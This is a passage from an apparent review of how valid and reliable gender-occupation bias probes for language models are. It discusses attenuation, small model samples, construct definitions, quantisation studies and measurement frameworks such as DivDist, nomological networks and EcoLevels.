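A low correlation between two probes shows that they order models or occupations differently, but it doesn't show why. One or both probes may be invalid. Noisy scores, too few models, models that hardly differ, or two valid probes of different constructs could also produce a low correlation. Psychologists usually check a new test against one that earlier research has validated. Desai and colleagues point out that few, if any, AI benchmarks have been validated this way, so when two of them disagree, neither can serve as the standard for the other.

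Further evidence can help to separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The scores are noisy | Repeating either probe with new items changes the order of the models, and averaging over more items raises the correlation |
| There are too few models | The confidence interval is wide and includes high correlations |
| The models hardly differ | The spread between models is little larger than the error, and the correlation rises when more varied models join |
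| One probe is invalid | Other probes of the construct agree with each other but not with this one, which follows something else, such as reading ability |
| Both are invalid | Neither agrees with other probes or responds when researchers deliberately change the bias |
| They measure different constructs | Each agrees with other measures of its own construct and predicts different outcomes |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Noise, a small sample and a lack of spread in the scores are worth ruling out first, because checking them requires no theory of bias.

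### How noise lowers a correlation

Random error in either probe pulls the correlation towards zero, an effect called attenuation. If the errors in the two probes are independent:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of probe 1 × reliability of probe 2)

Reliability is the share of the variation between models that comes from stable differences rather than chance. If two probes have a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the observed correlation is about 0.44, which is 0.8 times the square root of 0.6 × 0.5 (about 0.55). Even a perfect true correlation would appear as only about 0.55.

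The formula can also estimate the true correlation from the observed one. With the same reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.10 implies a true one of about 0.18, so a correlation close to zero stays low even after correcting for noise of this size.

The correction adjusts only for random error. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that repeating a test does not reveal an error that always goes in the same direction. Some models, for example, agree both that they are extroverts and that they are introverts. If this tendency to agree affects only one of two probes, it lowers their correlation, and the correction does not restore it. If it affects both, it is a method effect and can raise the correlation.

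### How reliable are bias probes?

In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) edited two benchmarks of gender-occupation bias in ways that should not have changed the results. In WinoGender, they swapped in synonyms or added an adjective or a clause, such as "who just returned from the beach" after "engineer". They counted how often a model linked "he" and "she" to different people in otherwise identical sentences. With the original sentences, a system built on SpanBERT looked less biased than the smallest version of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. It looked more biased than UnifiedQA when the added clause described the other person in the sentence, or when an adjective came before the occupation.

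The other benchmark, BiasNLI, tests whether a model draws unsupported conclusions, such as inferring from "A doctor bought a bagel" that a man bought a bagel. Making the verbs negative ("did not buy") cut one model's measured bias from 41.64 to 13.40 and changed its rank relative to a version of RoBERTa. Selvam and colleagues also scored five models on 100 random samples, each containing a tenth of the occupations. Three models' scores overlapped so much that their order depended on which occupations were sampled.

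Some of these edits may not be neutral. One of the added adjectives was "cruel", which could have gender associations of its own, and a negative sentence is not a paraphrase of a positive one. The random samples are cleaner evidence because only the selection of occupations changed.

Newer models can also give inconsistent answers. When Jung and colleagues changed the colon at the end of a questionnaire prompt to a question mark, most of the 17 models they tested kept at least three quarters of their answers. When they reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19 per cent of its answers about sexism, roughly what random choice would produce.

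Attenuation depends on whether the models keep their order from one audit to the next. In simulations in *BiAxisBias*, two independent single-template audits ordered 26.5 per cent of model pairs differently. For audits spread at random over all the templates, the figure was 6.7 per cent. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, these rates correspond to reliabilities of about 0.67 and 0.98. A true correlation of 0.8 between two probes would then appear as 0.54 if both used single templates and 0.78 if both sampled broadly.

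The 0.67 reflects more than noise, though, because the templates differ in task and role as well as wording. A researcher who thinks each task has its own bias would not count a change of task as error, so they would estimate a higher reliability from the same answers.

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026) reports Cronbach's alpha, which is high when the answers to several questions rise and fall together. Six of its ten counselling situations reached 0.60, a threshold the researchers had lowered from the conventional 0.70. Reliabilities like those in the worked example are therefore realistic. But a high alpha across many responses does not guarantee that the questions distinguish one model from another. Jung and colleagues decided against alpha because it requires a suitable sample of individuals, and it is unclear what a sample of language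 models would look like.

### Too few models, or too little difference between them

Suppose a researcher compares seven models, as Lum and colleagues did with their short tests, and observes the correlation of 0.44. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.90, so the probes could rank the models in nearly the same order or tend to rank them in opposite orders. With 53 models, the interval would be 0.19 to 0.63. A correlation of 0.44 would need at least 21 models to be statistically significant at the usual level.

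These calculations treat the models as independent, but many are different sizes or versions of the same model. Seven models from two families provide less evidence than seven unrelated ones. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families of models when they calculated their confidence intervals.

Adding models helps less if they are all alike, because reliability depends on the models as well as on the probe. Suppose the random error in a score has a standard deviation of 3 points. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 6, reliability is 36 / (36 + 9) = 0.8. If the true scores have a standard deviation of only 2, the same probe has a reliability of 4 / (4 + 9) = 0.31. If two probes both had these reliabilities and their true scores had a correlation of 0.8, the observed correlation would fall from 0.64 to 0.25.

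In the comparison experiments by Marcuzzi and colleagues, ten main models answered ambiguous BBQ questions about gender with written reasoning. The published figures imply that their absolute scores all fell between 0 and 0.04 when they judged one person at a time, and between 0.06 and 0.34 when they chose between two people. Any other probe would probably correlate poorly with the first set of scores because they vary so little across models.

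Reliability can be impossible to calculate when a model's answers don't vary. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the maximum rating of 7 on all four scales in all 210 trials of one condition, which left alpha undefined. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) describes a similar problem in a test of geographic bias. GPT-6 Luna's bias score was near zero because its ratings bunched around 5, and they stayed bunched when the researchers reworded the prompt. Another model's ratings of how intelligent people are in different places correlated strongly and negatively with infant mortality in every version of the prompt. Both results were stable, but only the second model's ratings distinguished much between places.

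Two valid probes may also correlate weakly because they are sensitive to different parts of the range of bias. Van der Wal and colleagues compare a probe that covers only part of the range to asking schoolchildren to calculate 8!, 9! and 10!, which separates the best at arithmetic from one another but not the average from the weak. Similarly, one bias probe could separate extremely biased models from very biased ones, while another could separate mildly biased models from unbiased ones.

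### Occupations or models

Two probes can rank occupations similarly but rank models differently by bias, as with the prompted models earlier. The table uses invented leanings for three models, in percentage points towards men, to show how much the correlations can differ. Each cell lists the values for carpenter, engineer, teacher and nurse, in that order.

| Model | Word linking | Stories |
|---|---|---|
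| A | 60, 30, −30, −60 | 10, 5, −5, −10 |
| B | 40, 20, −20, −40 | 20, 10, −10, −20 |
| C | 20, 10, −10, −20 | 30, 15, −15, −30 |

Within each model, the two probes correlate at 1 across the four occupations. Across the models, the correlation between average absolute leanings is −1, because A is the most biased model and C the least on the word-linking task, while the order is reversed on the stories. Pooling all twelve combinations of model and occupation gives a correlation of 0.71. All three figures are correct, but only the correlation across models helps someone choose a model.

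*MIRAGE* argues that if scores from different test conditions correlate highly, a benchmark that uses only plain completions will correctly rank methods of reducing bias. Supporting that claim requires a correlation across the methods, but *MIRAGE* reports correlations across prompts within each model. Those can show which prompts cause trouble in both conditions.

### Should measures of one construct agree at all?

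We should expect two measures of the same construct to correlate only if the construct causes both scores. *A formative measurement validation methodology for survey questionnaires* (2025) distinguishes reflective constructs, which cause their indicators, from formative constructs, which are caused by their indicators. Gender-occupation association is reflective if a single tendency in the model raises both its word-linking score and its pronoun score. The two scores should then correlate, and dropping one would make the measurement less precise without changing what it measures.

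Socioeconomic status is a common example of a formative construct. It combines income, education and occupation, and someone who loses a job drops in status without becoming less educated. Bollen and Lennox explained in 1991 that the usual advice to look for correlated indicators does not apply to such constructs. An index of gender harm in hiring could work the same way. It might combine gaps in callbacks, salary estimates and reference letters, and a model could estimate lower salaries for women without rejecting more of them. Removing the salary gap because it correlated poorly with the others would remove a real harm from the index.

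Even when a construct is formative, each part has to be measured reliably, and the researcher has to justify the choice of parts and their weights. The researcher also has to classify the construct as formative before seeing the results. Expecting two probes to agree and then calling the construct formative when the probes disagree makes the original claim impossible to refute.

High agreement does not guarantee quality either. Van der Wal and colleagues note that a test made of copies of one item would be perfectly consistent, and that we should not expect very high consistency from a test covering several kinds of bias.

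### One trait, several or only a label

One reason to treat gender-occupation bias as a single trait is that a model learns about nurses from the same training text whether it later completes a sentence or writes a story. Another is that probes often agree on which occupations lean towards men. If the bias is a single trait, one good measurement could support predictions about untested uses.

The weak correlations across models are the main evidence against this view. Noise and small samples explain some of them, but do not readily explain why scores for different groups on the same benchmark agree so much better than scores for the same group on different benchmarks. Even a strong correlation would not settle the matter. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* shows that a common factor extracted from capability benchmarks is often a proxy for model size, and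 the same could be true of one extracted from bias scores.

Another possibility is that models have several separate tendencies. The hiring audits already suggested two, a link between occupations and genders and a general preference for men or women. A third might be a readiness to use gender even when better evidence is available. If so, probes of the same tendency should agree with each other, but probes of different tendencies need not. The risk is that researchers invent a new tendency to explain every disagreement, until each probe has its own construct.

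The broad term "gender bias" can reasonably be described as only a label for behaviours that people have reason to dislike, since it covers insults, pay gaps and missing pronouns. That description is less convincing for gender-occupation association, because it would not explain why such different probes so often put carpenters and nurses at opposite ends of the scale.

The present evidence fits several tendencies better than one, at least for differences between models, but it does not exclude a weak common trait. A shared association could also explain why results differ across occupations within a model, even if post-training on particular tasks explains most of the differences between models.

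### Changing the cause

An experiment can test for a common cause more directly than a correlation can. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) explains that psychometrics tends to assume that a trait causes the responses to a test. If one association drives word linking, stories and CV ratings, then strengthening or weakening it should move all three scores in the same direction. If the probes measure separate tendencies, their scores could move independently.

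Van der Wal and colleagues suggest removing the parts of a model that a measure identifies as biased and checking whether harmful behaviour declines. The intervention must not remove all information about gender, because every gender score would fall if the model could no longer tell men from women, even if the biases had nothing else in common. It must also affect more than the words used in the probes, which the experiments with altered word embeddings did not do.

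Quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its numbers with fewer bits, offers a partial test. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the group that ran the comparison experiments, measured four models before and after seven kinds of compression. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the bias scores covering gender, race and religion. RedditBias gives the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence, so 50 is neutral. BBQ scores are for ambiguous questions and are multiplied by 100. MMLU is a test of general knowledge and problem-solving.

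| Version | RedditBias | BBQ | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4 | 3.8 | 63.1 |
| Compressed to 3 bits with AWQ | 66.7 | 13.0 | 42.6 |
| Compressed to 4 bits with SmoothQuant | 65.7 | 2.3 | 47.5 |

AWQ lowered the bias score on one benchmark and more than tripled it on the other. SmoothQuant, which also compresses the intermediate results of the model's calculations, lowered both scores. The published changes for all four models allow a rough version of the intervention test. If the two scores shared a cause, their changes should correlate positively, but the correlation is about −0.2 across the 27 combinations of model and compression with figures for both benchmarks. Most kinds of compression barely changed either score, though, so much of this result may be noise.

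A more serious problem, judging by the MMLU results, is that compression also damages ability. The researchers found that the compressed models gave lower probabilities to both stereotypical and non-stereotypical sentences. They conclude that the models became more uncertain, not less biased, and that the scores from written answers show the true effect. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less secure. Under BBQ's usual formula, a model whose named answers are stereotypical 60 per cent of the time scores 3.8 if it wrongly names someone in 19 per cent of cases and 13.0 if it does so in 65 per cent. The whole increase could therefore come from choosing "cannot be determined" less often, with no change in the share of named answers that are stereotypical.

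Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, ran a much larger study of ten models, 50 compressed versions and 13 bias datasets. After correction for the number of tests, 11.4 per cent of the changes in overall bias were significant. The effect depended heavily on the dataset, with up to 41 per cent of the results changing on a set of multiple-choice role-play questions but hardly any on BBQ or StereoSet.

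Compression was about equally likely to raise or lower bias, so it acted more like a random disturbance. Many individual answers changed even where the overall score did not, including 13 to 14 per cent on BBQ and on a version of word assignment. The changes were concentrated in answers the model had been uncertain about. On a test of multi-turn conversations, one kind of 4-bit compression moved Qwen 2.5 3B from fifth least biased model to least biased. These results are better evidence about the reliability of bias scores than about how many traits lie behind them.

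Researchers could learn more by training copies of one model on the same text, with the genders of workers swapped in a different share of it for each copy. They would check that reading ability and an unrelated bias, such as religious bias, stayed the same, then give every copy a word-linking test, a story task and a set of CVs to rate. If a single association drives the results of all three, the scores should shift together as the share of swapped text increases. If the word links and stories shift but the CV ratings do not, the ratings probably depend on something else, or the CVs contain enough evidence that the association has little influence.

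## How do measurement frameworks define the construct before choosing the task?

Researchers can predict which bias scores should correlate only if they have already decided what the scores are supposed to measure. In measurement frameworks from the social sciences, researchers therefore define the construct and state what they would observe if a model had it, and only then look for a task that could reveal it. Many bias probes were built without such a definition, and critics who inspected them found items that measure something other than the intended construct or nothing at all.

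### Measurement models

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, proposed this approach for research on fair algorithms. A measurement model is a statistical model that links a construct to things researchers can observe, and it always contains assumptions. Even height needs one:

measurement = true height + error

If the errors are random and cancel out, the average of many measurements approaches the true height. Self-reported heights on dating websites violate that assumption, because men exaggerate more often than women, and by more. Averaging thousands of profiles would not correct a comparison between the sexes.

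Researchers also have to assume which observable things a construct is connected to. For example, some US health systems use software to choose patients for extra care, and the software predicts each patient's future costs on the assumption that costs reflect needs. But Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs, partly because they had less access to care, so the software could predict costs perfectly and still measure need badly. In one such system, only 18 per cent of the patients selected were Black.

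Every bias probe relies on a measurement model, even if no one writes it down. Using the share of men in stories about engineers to measure gender-occupation association assumes that nothing else affects that share. This assumption failed for the OLMo 3 stories, so a better measurement model would have separate terms for the association and for a general preference for one gender.

Jacobs and Wallach want researchers to test such assumptions with several kinds of evidence. Besides convergent, discriminant and predictive validity, they list face validity (the scores look plausible), content validity (the procedure covers the whole construct and nothing else), hypothesis validity (the scores support interesting hypotheses about the construct) and consequential validity (using the scores has acceptable effects). They regard validity as a matter of degree, so no single test can establish it.

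### From a broad concept to a score

Two political scientists, Robert Adcock and David Collier, divided measurement into four levels in *Measurement Validity* (2002), partly to keep disputes about concepts apart from problems of measurement. Chouldechova and colleagues adapted the levels to generative AI in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024), as did Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*. In the version by Wallach and colleagues, the levels are:

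- the background concept, which is everything people might mean by a term such as "gender bias"
- the systematised concept, which is an explicit definition that also states which observable things count and how they combine
- the measurement instruments, such as prompts, classifiers, instructions for annotators and scoring rules
- the measurements, which are the scores themselves.

Systematisation is the move from the first level to the second, and operationalisation begins only after it. Chouldechova and colleagues provide a template for researchers to complete: measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]. For the running example, this might be the average strength of gender-occupation association in bedtime stories from the English-speaking users of an app. The population is hard to specify for many probes, because 40 sentences written by researchers are not a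 sample of what users do.

The table applies the levels to gender-occupation association twice. Its classification column uses the version of *Bias in Bios* that changes only the gender cues.

| Level | Sentence completion | Biography classification |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Models link some jobs with men and others with women | The same |
| Systematised concept | Knowing only the job, the model favours one gender | Given the same account of someone's work, the model recognises the job more readily for one gender |
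| Instrument | The prompt "nurse is" and lists of male and female words | Biographies without the job title, in "he" and "she" versions |
| Measurement | Male share minus female share | Difference in the share of biographies recognised |

The two probes differ at the second level, the definition, before anyone writes a prompt. By contrast, reading a model's probabilities after a WinoBias sentence and putting the same sentence into a multiple-choice question can use the same definition and differ only in the instrument. The original gap in *Bias in Bios* is based on yet another definition, because it compares different men and women.

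In terms of probability, completion estimates how likely a woman is, given that the person is a nurse. Classification estimates how likely "nurse" is, given a woman and her biography. Bayes' rule connects the two. Imagine a model that gives "she" a probability of 0.90 for nurses and 0.15 for surgeons, and that otherwise considers the two jobs equally likely. If the pronoun and the rest of the biography are independent sources of evidence about the job, then:

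odds of surgeon over nurse = (probability of the pronoun for surgeons / probability of the pronoun for nurses) × odds from the rest of the text

When the rest of the biography favours "surgeon" over "nurse" by 50 to 1, the model's odds of "surgeon" are 8.3 to 1 for a woman and 425 to 1 for a man, so it classifies both as surgeons. When the rest of the biography favours "surgeon" by only 3 to 1, the odds are 0.5 to 1 for the woman and 25.5 to 1 for the man, so it classifies her as a nurse and him as a surgeon. The association between gender and occupation is equally strong in both cases, but it changes the classification only when the biography is vague.

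Real models may not follow Bayes' rule, but the calculation shows how two valid probes could disagree. Researchers could test this explanation, since completion scores should predict the classification gap better for vague biographies than for detailed ones. Wallach and colleagues make a more general point about convergent validity: if two instruments share a definition, a disagreement between them indicates a problem with an instrument, but if their definitions differ, the problem could be in a definition, an instrument or both.

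### What inspections of existing benchmarks found

Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined four benchmarks made of paired sentences: StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and WinoGender. They looked for any clear definition of stereotyping behind each benchmark, rather than imposing their own, and checked whether the items matched it. Four of the researchers labelled all 120 WinoGender templates and random samples of 100 tests from the other datasets.

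| Benchmark | Pairs with no fault | Pairs with no fault or only basic ones |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, within a sentence | 6% | 10% |
| StereoSet, between sentences | 0% | 9% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 3% | 7% |
| WinoBias, grammar sufficient | 38% | 48% |
| WinoBias, world knowledge needed | 22% | 28% |
| WinoGender | 58% | 59% |

Basic faults include typing errors, missing words and sentences that differ in more than one way. Ignoring these faults barely improves the figures, so proofreading would not have fixed most of the items.

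"Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon" takes its title from a StereoSet item. The item gives the model a sentence about liking Norwegian salmon (misspelt), then has it choose between an exchange student who stars in art shows and drama performances and one who stars in the football team. StereoSet labels this as a test of racial stereotypes, although Norwegian is a nationality and neither continuation has much to do with salmon. One CrowS-Pairs item pairs "Vince was poor so he had very little money" with a version in which Vince is rich. A model that understands the sentence will prefer "poor", so that preference is evidence of reading ability rather than prejudice.

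The faults in WinoBias matter most when measuring gender-occupation association. In one item, a supervisor berates an accountant "for his poor behavior", and the answer key links "his" to the supervisor. A system that sensibly chooses the accountant gets no credit. In another, a labourer convinces a clerk to give up because "he" or "she" was stronger. A system might link "he" to the labourer because it associates strength with men, or with labourers, so the item tests at least two associations at once.

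Some faults come from the design of a whole benchmark. StereoSet varies the description and keeps the group the same, as in "The mother was caring" and "The mother was mean". That comparison cannot detect the belief that mothers are more caring than fathers, which Blodgett and colleagues consider the more harmful stereotype. A researcher who had first defined the construct as that belief would have varied the parent instead.

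These percentages depend on the inspectors' judgement and measure how common faults are, not how much they change a model's score. Faults that shift scores in random directions partly cancel out over 1,500 pairs. Faults like the one in the Vince sentence all shift a competent model's score in the same direction, and adding more pairs with such faults makes the score more stable but not more valid.

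A later survey found that definitions were also missing beyond the four datasets. *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless et al., 2023) narrowed 406 papers down to 77 that used prompts or templates to measure bias in language models. It classified the 90 bias tests in those papers by what each was meant to measure and how.

| What they found | Share of the 90 tests |
|---|---|
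| Unclear which bias the test measures | 11% |
| Unclear how a good model would behave | 22% |
| Gives no reasons for its choice of words for social groups | 71% |
| Does not even list those words | 20% |
| Covers only the general language model, not an application | 68% |
| Uses a single model | 42% |
| Covers English only | 87% |

The 11 per cent figure makes the field look better than it is, because a test counted as clear if it described its target as stereotyping, even though papers defined stereotypes differently. Some treated them as widely held beliefs and others as negative ones. The negative definition would exclude the belief that women are caring. About a quarter of the tests measured bias through the sentiment of generated text, which would also miss this belief because a sentence praising women as caring sounds positive.

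The survey gives the reference point for occupations, either parity or the actual workforce, as an example of an outcome that papers need to state. Many papers build parity into their tests and rarely discuss that choice. The number of tests that use only one model also helps explain why there is so little evidence of convergent validity across models.

### One definition and five measures

In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Bommasani and Liang (2022) tried to follow the recommended order of defining the construct before choosing the task. They define social bias as the difference between the observed and reference associations of a concept, such as "scientist", with social groups, such as men and women. Bias is therefore always relative to a reference. A translation system that exactly reproduces the associations in its training text has no bias relative to that text, but may have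 a lot relative to a reference in which the associations are equal across groups.

Their framework, DivDist, turns the definition into a formula with three steps. The researcher measures the strength of the association between the concept and each group, divides each strength by their total to get shares, and adds up the distances from the reference shares:

bias = |share for group 1 − reference for group 1| + |share for group 2 − reference for group 2| + …

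Suppose 80 passages link carpenters with men and 20 link them with women. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2. Against a reference of equal shares, the bias is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Against the WinoBias workforce figures, in which 2 per cent of carpenters are women, it is 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.36. The passages lean towards men by the first reference and towards women by the second, but the formula discards the direction. (For individual occupations, Bommasani and Liang restore the sign and halve the scale, so −0.5 means that every association is with men.)

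Only the first step changes from one kind of material to another, and this is how one definition yields five measures:

- Human judges read passages of text and decide which group each one links with the occupation.
- A program counts the passages that mention the occupation and words for only one of the groups.
- For static word vectors, the strength is the cosine between the average vector for the occupation and the average vector for the group.
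- For a model such as BERT, the researcher averages each word's vectors over many sentences and then takes the cosine.
- Alternatively, a small classifier learns from human labels to read the group off BERT's vector for the occupation, and the researcher counts its answers.

Bommasani and Liang then put the measures through eight tests, six of validity and two of reliability.

| Test | What they did | Result |
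|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Scored six stereotyped occupations, plus "businessman" and "businesswoman" | Matched US stereotypes, except for librarians in measures using Wikipedia |
| Content validity | Compared the formula with the definition | A match, by argument |
| Convergent validity | Compared human and automated scores for text | Rank correlation of 0.898 over eight occupations |
| Predictive validity | Compared word-vector scores with US labour statistics | For gender, 0.83 across decades and 0.42 across 104 occupations |
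| Hypothesis validity | Used the measures to study how bias grows and whether it can be removed | New findings, with no known answers to check them against |
| Consequential validity | Added the measures to HELM, a public set of benchmarks | Left open |
| Agreement between annotators | Had five researchers label 40 passages | Fleiss' kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect |
| Sensitivity | Changed the word lists and parts of the formula | Rank correlations with the original scores of 0.79 or above |

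The measures clearly passed both reliability tests and largely passed the face validity test. They associated librarians with men in Wikipedia text, which Bommasani and Liang reasonably attribute to Wikipedia's coverage of senior posts that men have usually held.

The evidence on predictive validity is mixed. The comparison across decades averages the scores over all the occupations, which leaves about ten data points. Women's share of employment rose over most of the century, so almost anything else that moved steadily in one direction would correlate with it. The comparison across 104 occupations is more demanding, and there the new measure, DivDist, scored 0.42, lower than an earlier measure from the inventors of WEAT (0.505) and another cosine measure (0.633). Two other earlier measures scored below 0.07, so the test does separate good measures from poor ones.

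One hypothesis test examined eight methods for removing bias from word vectors. Each improved the score it targeted, but by the new measure bias rose in six cases, stayed the same in one and fell in one. Most of the methods targeted a score that, according to Bommasani and Liang, adds the two genders' associations when it should subtract one from the other. They found this flaw by comparing the formula with the definition. But the increases in bias are evidence against the methods only if one already trusts the new measure.

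### Does agreement within one formula extend to other tasks?

Bommasani and Liang did not run the usual test of convergent validity because they knew of no other measure credible enough to serve as a standard. Their substitute test shows that a program can stand in for human readers of the same passages. This is good evidence for the program, but the test compares two ways of applying one definition to one body of text. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with unvalidated measures gives "a false sense of security". In their example, the scores of software that predicts reoffending from arrest records would probably correlate with those of other software that uses arrests, but all of them would miss the crimes that led to no arrest.

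The published scores also depend heavily on the first step of the formula. For carpenters, averaging BERT's vectors gives −0.02 and the classifier gives −0.384, although both measures use the same model on the same text. The two measures rank the six stereotyped occupations similarly (a rank correlation of about 0.83), but the sizes of their scores are not comparable, even though they share a formula.

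Bommasani and Liang found that GPT-2's internal vectors amplify the gender bias in its training text while the text it generates does not, but some of this apparent amplification could come from a change of measure. They measured the training and generated text with an automated count, and the vectors with a classifier trained on human labels. In their Wikipedia data, human judgements gave larger scores than automated counts for seven of the eight occupations. The comparison between training text and generated text is more reliable because it uses the same count for both.

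None of the five measures has a model perform a task such as resolving pronouns or rating applicants. Researchers could extend the formula to such tasks, but they would still have to decide what counts as an association. For example, a classifier in *Bias in Bios* recognised 54.5 per cent of female surgeons and 71 per cent of male surgeons. The formula gives a bias of 0.13 if the strength of association is the share of surgeons recognised, but 0.22 if it is the share missed. The formula does not determine which of these values is equivalent to a score of 0.6 in sentence completion.

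Agreement among the five measures would therefore be weak evidence of validity across tasks. Testing this requires measures with different formulas and materials, preferably arranged so that researchers can separate the effect of the bias from the effect of the method, as in the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

### Defining a construct by its relations

A definition can also state how the construct relates to other things. Cronbach and Meehl called the resulting set of predictions a nomological network. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and researchers test a measure by checking whether its scores relate to other scores as predicted.

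Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that nomological networks are currently the best basis for testing language models. Under a rival causal account from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, a test is valid only if the construct exists and causes the differences in scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding because researchers who study models' internal workings have mainly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as facts about Paris or addition, and nothing comparable for reasoning. A second rival account, from Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, judges validity by the evidence for a particular interpretation and use of a score. Freiesleben objects that it gives little help in working out what a complex construct means.

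The recommended procedure is to draw the network, design and check a benchmark for each narrow task in it, test whether the scores correlate as predicted, and revise the benchmarks or the network if they do not. Freiesleben's worked example is reasoning. A long-established theory of human abilities divides reasoning into tasks such as continuing a sequence and solving syllogisms, and the network predicts that reasoning will correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.

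The paper does not discuss social bias, but a small network for gender-occupation association might contain these predictions:

1. Across occupations, scores follow the share of women in each job.
2. Across models, word linking, story writing and sentence completion correlate with one another.
3. Across models, none of them correlates much with reading ability.
4. The association affects classification more when a biography is vague.

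The evidence so far supports the first prediction but offers little support for the second. BBQ accuracy would fail the third because it correlates more strongly with reasoning than with other bias benchmarks. Researchers could test the fourth on *Bias in Bios* if they sorted the biographies by how confidently a classifier identifies the job without the gender cues.

When a prediction fails, the network does not show whether the measure or the theory is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is immature. That advice suits reasoning, where psychologists have tested the theory for decades, better than it suits bias in language models. No theory as well tested predicts how a model's word associations should affect its stories or ratings, and theories about people may not transfer. In the questionnaire study described earlier, for example, models'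 sexism scores did not predict their behaviour in the way that human scores predict people's.

Borsboom mainly objects that correlations are never enough, however large. Freiesleben replies that if a causal structure exists, it should produce systematic correlations, so a fit with the network is at least necessary. For bias, researchers can go beyond correlations with the kind of training experiment proposed earlier, which would be much harder to arrange for a capability as broad as reasoning. A network that includes predictions about such experiments would answer much of Borsboom's objection without requiring researchers to settle first whether the construct exists.

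### Cost and value judgements

One objection to all these frameworks is the work they require. Jacobs and Wallach accept that validation can be time-consuming. Wallach and colleagues concede that getting the field to adopt their framework would take a lot of work, but argue that any other way of improving current practice would too. They add that the framework would create little extra work for researchers who already think about their assumptions, and that using it doesn't require consulting social scientists, though doing so is wise when the stakes are high.

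That reply is persuasive for systematisation but less so for the rest. Stating which bias a test measures and how a good model would behave takes a page or two, though a fifth of the surveyed tests lacked the second. Full validation takes more work. Bommasani and Liang ran eight tests and still had to improvise one and leave another open. A team that wants to check a new model this week will not do that much work, which is a good reason to validate a few probes thoroughly and reuse them. Even then, Wallach and colleagues want researchers to re-examine validity whenever they use an instrument in a new context.

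A more fundamental objection is that a framework cannot determine which definition to choose. Jacobs and Wallach agree, but they consider it an advantage that a framework brings the choice into the open. Their main example is COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its critics showed that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its developer replied that a high-risk label meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Except in special cases, no program can satisfy both standards when the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ. The dispute was about what fairness requires, although it looked mathematical, and the people whom the program affects have as much to say about that as statisticians do.

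In *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) have researchers define fairness by stating what benefit or harm is at stake, which factors should make no difference to it and which may justify a difference. A system is fair if people who are alike in the justifying factors have the same chances of the benefit, whatever their other characteristics. In an applicant-rating task, the benefit is the rating, gender should not affect it and qualifications may justify a difference. People can still disagree about a career break, which some employers would treat as lost relevant experience and others as a stand-in for motherhood.

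Truong and colleagues applied this scheme to three published measures of stereotyping in generated text. They found that each measure captured a different aspect of stereotyping and that none allowed any factor to justify a difference. One compares the sentiment of stories about different occupations, so a sadder story about an undertaker could count as unfair. The scheme fits applicant rating better than sentence completion, because nobody receives a rating or a job when a model completes "nurse is". Someone who objects to that association has to explain the harm differently, such as by its effect on readers.

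Truong and colleagues say that their framework does not resolve moral disagreements. Neither does DivDist, but it lets researchers report a model's bias relative to both equal shares and the workforce, so readers who reject one reference can use the other.

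## How does EcoLevels match a probe to a research question, and do its predictions hold?

Morehouse and colleagues designed the EcoLevels framework to help researchers who know which construct interests them choose among dozens of published bias probes. Their central advice is to use a probe whose task matches the task in the research question, and the evidence supports this. They also make four predictions about how results should differ between kinds of probe. Published results give these predictions mixed support, and nobody appears to have tested any of them fully.

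### From a question to a probe

A researcher using EcoLevels first decides whether the project covers one social group or several, and one domain, such as hiring, or many. The researcher then names the construct as narrowly as the project allows. Morehouse and colleagues stress that gender bias and gender-occupation bias are different constructs. They also stress that a narrow question is easier for other researchers to find, since the broader term returns over 350 times as many search hits.

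The researcher then names the task in the question and decides whether the results should support a conclusion about associations the model has absorbed or one about risks to users. The researcher chooses a probe only after these steps, based on its ecological validity and the level at which it tests for bias.

| Level | What the probe looks for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Associations | Links between concepts that persist across tasks | Sentence templates, pronoun resolution |
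| Task-dependent decisions | Bias in a particular kind of decision | BBQ, CrowS-Pairs, *Bias in Bios* |
| Naturalistic output | Bias in the kind of text that real users request | Writing reference letters |

Morehouse and colleagues apply the criteria to a pool of 24 probes. For the question "Do models link occupations with gender?", the construct is gender-occupation association and the task is linking. A template such as "nurse is" fits, but a reference letter does not, because a letter depends on much besides the link, including the style the model has learned for references. Twelve probes meet the criteria for this question.

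Now suppose the question is "Can models disadvantage applicants?" The relevant tasks are judging applicants and writing on their behalf. The template no longer fits, because nobody loses a job when a model completes "nurse is" with "she". A lukewarm reference letter, however, could hurt an applicant's chances. Seven probes remain for this question.

The two questions also explain why name pairing and CV rating need not contradict each other. Name pairing is the wrong probe for testing whether a model would widen hiring gaps.

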